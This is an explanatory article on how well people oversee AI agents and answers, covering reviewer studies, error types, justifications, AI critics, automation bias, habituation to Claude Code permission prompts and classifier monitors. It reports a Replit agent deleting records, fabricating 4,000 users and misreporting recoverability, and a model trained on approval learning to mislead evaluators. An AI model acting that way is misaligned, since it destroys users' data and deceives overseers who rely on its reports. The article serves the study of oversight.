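Counts derived from the published percentages and average confidence scores indicate that those two answers came entirely from a drop in false alarms, where participants rejected a correct answer. There were two false alarms with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. With either interface, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers, even though they knew they were there to check and had the browser open. For the ordinary trace, d′ was about 1.5 and c about 0.6, which is again a bias towards accepting.

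Participants' confidence changed more. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new interface. The researchers call this a large effect, with a difference of 0.85 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be tiny.

When people accepted a right answer, their confidence was 5.0 with the ordinary trace and 4.7 with the new interface. People were therefore noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones when they used the ordinary trace, but not when they used the new interface. An organisation that asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure could have used this difference with the ordinary trace, but would have had no such signal with the new interface. The comparison includes only 11 missed errors for each interface,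 so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks misled participants. The column of ticks is the most visible thing on the screen, and some were wrong because they were based on the agent's own account. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which the researchers say may have narrowed the difference between the two interfaces' results. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

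### Six kinds of error

The errors in these and other studies can be sorted by what a reviewer would need to see them. The order below, from easier to harder, is rough because none of the studies measured how often reviewers caught each kind.

A visible slip is an error that a reviewer can find by comparing two things already on the screen. One participant in the first study added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added, while the browser showed only two in the cart, and the participant believed the log. People usually do better than this with visible slips. In the third study, most participants checked the agent's arithmetic, and several compared the text with the screenshots, but they then missed errors elsewhere in the same run.

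An omission is harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. When the agent listed tuna appetizers, it usually failed to scroll to the examples in the website's appetizer section, although the heading was in view. The user got a tidy file of recipes and would have needed some idea of how many there should be to see that any were missing. One participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

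An agent's unstated assumptions about a user can produce an answer that is correct only for someone else. The Seattle Aquarium has cheaper tickets for Washington state residents, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked about residency and the other because they happened to be watching. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington, so a user who asked about both places would have received prices based on contradictory assumptions. The museum lists all its prices on one page, whereas the aquarium's website makes visitors tick a box to claim residency, and the agent took the easier path on both sites.

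In plausible but wrong reasoning, each step makes sense, but together the steps don't establish the conclusion. One task asked for highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. An agent can look up the hikes, open the reviews and check the ratings without finding out whether the reviewers had children. One participant spotted this gap.

People need expertise or outside checking to recognise some errors. Another task asked for a link to the dog genome version that was most recent in May 2020. The agent returned a page from one genome archive, but the right answer was a directory in another. Someone who doesn't work with genomes can't tell from the link that it's wrong.

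People who lack the knowledge to check an answer have to judge it by how it reads. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from chatbots. About two thirds of those who used chatbots had come across such statements. Of these, 58% named poor content as the main sign, such as answers that contradicted each other, and 5% relied on intuition or common sense. A well-written, consistent false statement shows neither sign. The survey can't count errors that people never noticed, and 14% of the users weren't sure whether they had come across a false statement.

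Finally, a person's standard can shift. A participant who asked for all the tuna appetizers saw that the agent had found five of the six and decided that five was probably good enough. Others wanted more once they saw what was available, so a result that met their original request no longer satisfied them. The list of five recipes fails the written task but satisfies the person who wrote it. Researchers have to choose one standard before a hit rate is meaningful, and the second and third studies did so by using benchmark tasks with a single correct answer. In ordinary use, the user may be the only person who can choose the standard.

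### Why a sensible process misleads

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Accepting a wrong AI output is called *overreliance*, and here it happened to people who had in a sense checked the agent's work by comparing what it did with what they would have done.

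A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the process looks reasonable in 90% of runs that end in a right answer and in 80% of runs that end in a wrong one. If half of all answers are wrong, seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 53%. Modern agents nearly always produce a sensible plan. A step labelled "find the youth ticket price" looks the same in the plan whether the agent read the price on the aquarium's website or made it up. The error is in the execution, which the summary doesn't show. This fits the flowchart's low hit rate, though the study is too small to prove it.

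Evidence on the screen can also lead people to miss errors. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting material for every condition they thought of. An agent shows the evidence it used, which leads the reviewer to follow the same reasoning. One participant complained that they could check only the sources the agent had chosen, not others on the web that might have disagreed.

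Looking at the process can still help reviewers. Several participants found errors by noticing a missing step, and people who had only the list of requirements complained that they had lost the context. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants in the third study were less likely than those in the second to explain a missed error by saying the process had seemed reasonable, but they still missed nearly half of the errors.

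Changing how people review an AI's decisions may help them find faults more than changing what they see. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised for training. They tested it with people who knew the strategy game StarCraft 2 and had to find flawed reasoning in an AI player. Two groups had the game and a full explanation of the AI's reasoning, and one of them also followed a fixed procedure. For each decision, a facilitator went over what was supposed to happen, and then the participant wrote down what happened, why, and what they had learned from it.

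Participants who followed the procedure were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, and a larger share of the faults they reported were real. Greater willingness to report faults would normally have led to more mistaken reports, so the procedure seems to have made participants more sensitive to real faults. This may be because reviewers who first decide what should happen can compare the agent's process with that. However, the experiment tested the procedure as a whole, so it can't show which step made the difference. The procedure is also slow because it needs a facilitator and goes through decisions one at a time.

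### Whether a justification helps

Most people who check an AI's answer have no trace to read, only the explanation the model gives with it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for such explanations called *error verifiability*, the degree to which a justification lets a reader tell whether the answer is correct.

To compute it, they first ask a rater to judge each answer without the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the rater accepted, wrong answers that the rater rejected, right answers that the rater rejected, and right answers that the rater accepted. Then a rater judges the answers with the justification. The score is the average of the accuracies in the four groups:

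v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

The subscripts stand for false positive, true negative, false negative and true positive, in the same order as the groups. Here a "positive" is an answer that the rater accepts, the reverse of the convention for hits and false alarms above. Weighting the groups equally prevents a rater from scoring well by accepting every answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts everything is 90% accurate, but scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones. Their v_bal is therefore 0.5, no better than guessing.

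Nineteen university students each judged sixteen answers to competition mathematics problems, eight with the model's justification and eight without. They were correct 80.9% of the time with the justification and 83.6% without it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The students had passed a test in this kind of checking and could work out much of the mathematics themselves. Three small language models that judged the same answers without reasoning first were right 85% of the time with a justification and 55% without one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a justification is most useful when it gives raters information they didn't already have.

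The language models agreed moderately with the students, so the researchers used those models as raters for the rest of their work. They followed two open models through the stages of training. On school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of one of them, Tulu 3.1, rose by 56 percentage points from the first stage to the last, while v_bal changed little. In the stage that teaches a model to produce the answers people prefer, its justifications made wrong answers harder to recognise. Among the wrong answers that raters had accepted without a justification, the share they recognised as wrong when given one fell from 72% to 60%. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal scores, and the loss was again concentrated in their wrong answers.

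Question difficulty could also explain the difference between the models. A more accurate model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on harder questions, where any justification is difficult to check. Sorting the answers by how well a rater does without the justification corrects for some of this, but probably not all. The models are also no longer current.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained on human approval. The training made the model no better at the tasks, but better at convincing the evaluators. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody had trained the model to deceive, but the training rewarded any answer that evaluators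 approved of, including wrong answers that looked right.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to fix the justifications by rewriting them without changing the answers. Numbered steps, a more professional style and simpler language had small and inconsistent effects, and all three made things worse on the school arithmetic problems. Wording answers less confidently when the model was less confident didn't work either, because the models' confidence was often high even when they were wrong. Making every answer sound uncertain was about as effective.

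Two methods did work, and both brought in information from outside the original justification. In the first, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and wrote the disagreements into the justification. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics, mostly because raters rejected more of the wrong answers. It didn't reliably help with factual questions, where it lowered the score for one model by 0.07. In the second method, used for factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the justification and marked the doubtful ones. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

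### AI critics

Reviewers increasingly have help from an AI critic, a model that marks another model's doubtful claims. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's best-known study of the idea, introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

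A critic has its own hit rate and false alarm rate, and in that study people were useful mainly for lowering the false alarm rate. The person needs to know the code well enough to judge whether the errors a critic reports are real, whereas the usual case for a human in the loop relies on the person to find the errors.

Zhu and colleagues provide newer evidence on the balance between errors caught and false alarms added, because v_bal counts both. A critic that made raters reject everything would gain on the wrong answers and lose as much on the right ones. On mathematics, the comparison with alternative answers helped raters judge wrong answers without making them worse at judging right ones. The gains show that the marked-up justifications contain more usable evidence, but the raters were language models, and a person with three minutes might not use that evidence the same way.

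How much a critic adds also depends on whether its evidence is independent of the reviewer's. If it is, and their judgements are combined optimally, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.0 and a critic with a d′ of 1.5 together reach √(1.0² + 1.5²), or about 1.8. If both read the same misleading trace, they tend to be wrong about the same cases, and the gain is smaller, possibly zero.

The ticks in the third web-agent study had this weakness because they depended entirely on the agent's account of its own work. Participants missed as many errors with the ticks as without them. A critic that opened the aquarium's website and looked for the youth price might have caught the guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their ticks, crosses and assumptions by hand. In a working product, a model would have to produce them, and the researchers warn that it would make its own mistakes.

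## Why reviewers stop noticing in routine use

Participants in the studies of summaries and justifications knew their task was to judge answers, and most judged fewer than twenty. At work, someone may approve hundreds of actions a day, nearly all harmless, while trying to finish their own work. They may then let through an error they are able to recognise, for several reasons.

*Habituation* is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The *rare-target effect*, or low-prevalence effect, is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets as they become rarer. *Loss of skill* is the decline of an ability that someone no longer practises.

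All four can end in the same wrong approval, but they depend on different things.

| Cause | What it depends on | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | How many similar requests the person has just answered | The hit rate falls over a session |
| Automation bias | Whether the person sees the AI's answer | The person does worse with wrong advice than with none |
| Rare-target effect | How rare errors are | The person catches a larger share when errors are common |
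| Loss of skill | How long ago the person last did the task unaided | The person does worse than before even without the AI |

### Operators who only watch

Much of the problem was familiar long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants and aircraft in which an automatic controller does the routine work and a human operator takes over when something abnormal happens. Skills fade without practice, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching the controller may no longer be good at running the process. Yet the operator has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. The knowledge needed to diagnose faults fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand,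 and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. An operator who suddenly has to step in makes decisions with very little information, and so does a developer who looks up from other work to answer a permission prompt.

Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She concluded that alarms had to do the monitoring, which left open who would notice a broken alarm. A traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Likewise, a click on "approve" is weak evidence that someone has read a command.

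She considered it a more serious irony that engineers install a controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. The operator can't redo the calculations in time and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. The participants who accepted a web agent's wrong answers because its process looked reasonable were judging it in much the same way.

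Bainbridge argued from other people's research on operators and made no measurements of her own. The other causes have experiments behind them.

### Rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

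This differs from the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the older vigilance experiments used brief signals, which a person could miss through a moment's inattention. An X-ray or a suitcase scan stays on the screen until the person moves on, so someone who misses something could have looked for longer. Sometimes the miss is partly a motor error. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes people who get so used to giving the "nothing here" response that they give it too fast.

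Signal detection theory offers another explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be careless. Suppose a reviewer wants as many correct verdicts as possible. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the best response criterion is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

When half of the outputs are wrong, the best criterion, c, is 0, and the reviewer should lean neither way. If only 1 output in 20 is wrong, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.28, like the strict and lenient reviewers in the earlier example, is ln(19) / 1.28 = 2.3. At that criterion, the reviewer is right 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than someone who accepts everything, but catches only about 5% of the errors.

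If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, *p* in the formula's denominator becomes *kp*. With k = 19, the best criterion in this example returns to 0 and the hit rate rises to 74%, but the reviewer also rejects 26% of the correct outputs. An organisation that wants to catch rare errors therefore has to accept many false alarms or find a way to raise d′.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the rare-target effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards. These are all visual searches, so the percentages may not apply to reading a command or an agent's trace.

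### Trusting a failing AI

Human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of the bias from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Wrong suggestions were too common among the last 40 for rarity to explain why the radiologists missed them.

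The AI in the mammogram study failed at a constant rate, but a more recent trial tested whether people notice when an AI gets worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 participants 40 recorded heart sounds to classify as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers by hand so that it classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, then six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the moving picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken.

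Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Researchers call the second approach *cognitive forcing* and hope that people who have already committed to an answer will weigh the AI's advice instead of just adopting it.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than if they had copied the AI. Later they did better than the AI, so they were overriding some of its errors, but worse than people working without its advice.

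That comparison is possible because the group that judged first recorded answers before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of those unassisted answers did not change significantly over the four blocks. Yet in the last block, this group's final answers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong by then, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

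In the last block, the groups differed by only slightly more than one recording in ten. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the published spread of scores, is roughly −2 to 27 percentage points. The trial therefore doesn't establish that doing the judging first does harm, but it offers no sign that judging first helps.

Participants who judged first became less confident in their unassisted answers from block to block, although these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest they began doubting themselves instead of the AI, perhaps because of the 96% they had heard about. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported noticing the decline.

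The participants had no patient to examine or medical history to consult, and the AI always got worse in the same order. In the last block, the mismatched pictures may have confused people independently of the AI's answers. A real malfunction could also be much subtler than an AI that is wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers watch for shifts in the statistics, which physicians cannot easily see while treating one patient after another.

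### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, a language-model classifier approves or blocks each potentially harmful action. Anthropic defended the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) with an experiment on how well people handle permission prompts.

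A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran, and the classifier was given the same commands.

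The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands (937 − 800, or 143 − 6) and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
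| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation, and few other measurements of habituation exist for people who supervise agents. But Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw the command late may have already differed from the others. For example, they may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest.

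Habituation within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of the testers who encountered a dangerous command early on approved it. Some may have brought the habit of approving from their normal work. Like Wolfe and colleagues' participants, they faced a single target among many harmless items. They also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and the project wasn't real. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully, but would also face more prompts over a working week than any tester did.

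The experiment has no figure for how often testers refused harmless commands, so d′ can't be calculated, and we can't tell whether people late in a session had become worse at telling commands apart or just readier to approve. The classifier's false alarm rate on the same sessions is missing too. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% for the version of that time, measured on 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. That version also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user might have said "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. Consent is less often in doubt with clearly dangerous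 commands, so the classifier probably handles them better than real mistakes.

Anthropic designed the experiment, built the classifier and published the results to justify a product decision. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for small design flaws to explain. But the experiment compared the classifier with people clicking through prompts in a test environment, so it provides little evidence about someone who reads each command carefully. The earlier post called auto mode "arguably a regression" for that person, and the August post still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

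A second comparison from the same company provides much weaker evidence. Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have kept manual approval for the riskiest work. That could produce such a gap even if both methods were equally safe. The figures also cover only flagged sessions and depend on the grading model's judgement of what the user had wanted.

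### What people approve and what they refuse

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that they have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1 in 100 were harmful. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse.

Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules cover programs such as Python that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In those sessions, a person may never see a dangerous command, no matter how reliably they would have caught it.

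People with more experience seem to supervise AI agents differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The difference may partly reflect who kept using the agent, since people who disliked it would rarely have reached 750 sessions. The higher interruption rate also doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. Users interrupted most often to supply missing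 technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Comparing plans with permission prompts suggests that agents should ask people about goals, preferences and limits, and leave routine safety checks to software, which doesn't get tired. Users reviewing a plan judge whether it matches what they want, which they know better than the agent does, and rejecting it causes little disruption and improves the result. With a permission prompt, they typically have to judge whether a technical command is safe. It nearly always is, they may not understand the command well enough to tell, and refusing it holds up the work.

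However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another layout, so a rejection does not always mean they caught an error. None of these figures measures how many dangerous plans users accept. Errors also occur when agents carry out sensible plans, as with the guessed ticket price.

### Approving each step without approving the result

Even a person who reads every prompt may approve something they never wanted. Huang (2026) makes this argument in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. A user describes a task in ordinary language, but the agent's permissions cover single operations, such as running a command or opening a file. Any harm lies in the combined outcome of many operations. A record of 47 approvals might not show where those steps led. Reviewing each step more carefully would not solve this, because each may be acceptable by itself.

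Huang's main example is an entrepreneur who spent days building a product with Replit's coding agent and had written his key restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and invented 4,000 users to cover the damage. It then told him the data was lost, although it could be recovered. Huang attributes this to a string of plausible steps that nobody challenged. But the deletion was destructive in itself, and a confirmation prompt at that moment could have prevented it if someone had read it. The case is at least as good an example of a missing or ineffective check on one operation as it is of the limits of such checks.

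The renamed account fits the argument better because a reviewer who saw the edit to the user directory but not the task might well have approved it.

One answer is to have people approve a description of the desired end state before the work begins. Huang cites a Google DeepMind framework under which people should delegate a task to an AI only if its outcome can be verified automatically. That would rule out much of what people now use agents for, such as making slide decks, because few users could formally specify a good one. Another answer is to judge each operation against everything the user has asked for. Anthropic's classifier is designed to do this using the user's messages and the agent's actions, but its mistakes about consent suggest that the problem is still difficult for software too.

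### The case that oversight wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these problems into a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has a job to finish while also judging whether each action is safe, keeping track of its plan and foreseeing consequences. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, so the user falls back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As the agent does more, the user gets less practice in the thinking that good review requires. People who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the knowledge they need to review its work.

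Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approvals and ratings to evaluate and train their systems. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training on those approvals favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer even less careful. The earlier finding that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing supports one part of this loop, but nobody has yet observed the whole loop in a deployed agent.

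The evidence for lasting damage is also thinner than their slogan suggests. They offer no experiment of their own, and their sources include complaints from developers on a blog and on Reddit, and a measurement of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from reviewing an agent. Much of the rest concerns people who use AI, whereas the slogan is about people who oversee it. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, and a night's rest might reverse it. Laboratory research can't easily show whether the damage lasts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes the field as split between controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks and largely conceptual work, neither of which follows reviewers through a year on the job.

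Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise partway through a long plan. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but reply that no interface can prevent fatigue in a long session or give reviewers knowledge they lack. Whether adaptation helps is an empirical question. The experienced Claude Code users who approve less and interrupt more have clearly adapted somehow, but no one has measured whether they now catch more errors.

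### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list about twenty remedies in six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Record your own view before seeing the agent's; choose when to see it; answer "what would change your mind?"; verify before a consequential action |
| Fewer and better decisions | Limit what the agent may do unasked; review finished units of work together; let software check what needs no judgement |
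| Monitoring the reviewer | Track review time and refusals; plant known errors; audit past decisions |
| Training | Do the task regularly without AI; learn which errors to expect and how to spot flagging attention |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts |
| Roles | Match reviewers to their expertise; keep them separate from those who benefit from approval; drop targets that reward speed |

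Two of the original ideas are to track whether reviewers stop asking for further information when the stakes rise, and to check whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires, for instance by becoming more confident and easier to skim. Neither has been tested in a trial.

Recording a view first has mixed support. Mitchell and colleagues rely on earlier work in which this reduced overreliance, but it did not help in the heart-sound trial. Slowing people down looks unpromising for rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the rare-target effect. Neither forcing slower responses nor having two people search together helped. The only thing that worked was inserting bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

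That result bears on whether to plant errors to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often for this purpose, because the operator would stop trusting it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* is more favourable and presents planted targets as a way to reduce the effect. The case for planted errors is stronger when they are used to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Anthropic's experiment planted one error per person and revealed a hit rate that could not have been worked out from the 97% approval figure. An organisation could do the same with its own reviewers, provided that the planted action can't run.

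There is some laboratory evidence that incentives help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity affected performance more than reward did. This fits the formula for the best criterion, under which a reviewer should be more willing to reject when missed errors are penalised more heavily. A company that pays reviewers by the number of approvals encourages them to reject less.

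Asking people fewer questions and giving routine checks to software has the largest measured effect. The evidence is the 89% that Anthropic's classifier blocked, and it comes only from Anthropic, which sells the classifier. Testers' performance fell over a session, so breaks and rotation might help, but Anthropic did not report whether testers recovered after a rest. Review times are easy to collect, and a sharp drop would be a useful warning. However, Mitchell and colleagues caution that collecting such data could become workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know a manager is timing them can also leave a prompt open while they do something else.

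Regular time on manual control or practice on a simulator, as Bainbridge suggested, is still the main remedy for loss of skill. She expected the most successful automated systems to need perhaps the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

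## Finding the faulty component by letting people do its work

Once someone has recognised a failure in a system with separate components, the natural way to start looking for the cause is to read what each component produced. The captioning system described earlier once mentioned a blender in its caption for a photograph that didn't contain one. Its records show that the detector had listed "blender", though with a low score of 0.57. The language model then generated an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. All three contributed, and reading the records more closely won't show which of them is worth repairing.

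Nushi and colleagues had crowd workers do one component's job properly, then checked whether the captions got better.

### One correction at a time

The method has four steps:

1. Workers rate the system's captions as they stand.
2. Workers look at what one component produced and correct it.
3. The researchers put the corrected output back in place and run the later components on it.
4. Workers rate the new captions.

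To correct several components, the researchers repeat the second and third steps for each one in the order the system runs them, so the people correcting the reranker see the captions that result from the earlier corrections.

Write V, L and R for the detector, the language model and the reranker, and x for the photograph. The caption is then R(L(V(x)), x), since the reranker also looks at the photograph. If V* is the detector with its list corrected by people and Q is the rating, the effect of correcting the detector is

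Q[R(L(V*(x)), x)] − Q[R(L(V(x)), x)]

averaged over the photographs. The two terms differ only in the detector's list, so a difference between the captions must come from the list. Someone who merely inspects the system can establish that the list was wrong and that the caption was wrong, but the caption might have been just as bad with a perfect list.

For this to work, workers must do only the component's job. Those who corrected the language model didn't see the photograph, because the language model doesn't take it as input. They marked sentences that read badly or made no sense, such as "A cat playing a video game", and the researchers deleted those sentences. For the detector, workers saw the photograph and added or removed words. For the reranker, they saw the photograph with its ten best captions in random order and chose up to three.

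### What the captions gained

Workers rated captions for 1,000 photographs from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or a 5.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Maximum cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | $250 |
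| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | $1,600 |

Rating the captions cost another $250, bringing the total for all the corrections to $1,850, or $1.85 per photograph. Half of that was spent on the component whose correction helped least, though nobody could have known this beforehand. The language corrections could be reused because later runs produced many of the same sentences. The phrases that workers had flagged also ruled out 16% of the top captions for a collection of 40,504 photographs.

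Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector and cost a little over half as much. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, and anyone inspecting the components would probably have started there too. That expectation was reasonable, because only 44% of the objects the detector listed belonged in the caption, according to the workers' corrected lists.

The reranker has an advantage in this test. It comes last, so a person doing its work can compensate for mistakes made by the other two components. That person also looks at the photograph and picks the caption that fits best, which is nearly the same judgement that the raters make afterwards. The 15.8 points therefore measure how much ideal reranking would improve the captions, and some of that gain comes from making up for faults in the other two components.

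The joint gain of 29.1 points is slightly larger than the sum of the three separate gains, 27.5 points. It would normally be smaller, because two corrections can rescue the same caption. Correcting only the detector left 76% of the unsatisfactory captions, correcting only the language model left 96%, and correcting only the reranker left 63%. If the corrections had worked independently, all three together would have left 0.76 × 0.96 × 0.63, or 46%. About 81% of all captions would then have been satisfactory, but the actual figure was 86.9%, so the corrections seem to have helped one another.

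For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among the ten candidates, which means reranking alone could produce a good caption for at most 80.8%. The complete set of corrections did better than that, so the earlier corrections must have added good captions to the ten.

Nushi and colleagues recommend combining a better detector with a more capable language model. Their published results cover each correction alone and all three together, but not pairs, so this combination remains untested.

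### Why blame is hard to assign

Nushi and colleagues describe three obstacles that ordinary ways of tracing a fault don't handle well.

Quality in such a system is a matter of degree. A caption can be accurate but vague, or detailed but slightly wrong, and all three components may be partly right at once. Satisfactory captions averaged 4.5 for accuracy and unsatisfactory ones 2.6, while their language scores were much closer, at 4.7 and 4.3. Deleting clumsy sentences helped so little partly because most captions with language mistakes also had other problems.

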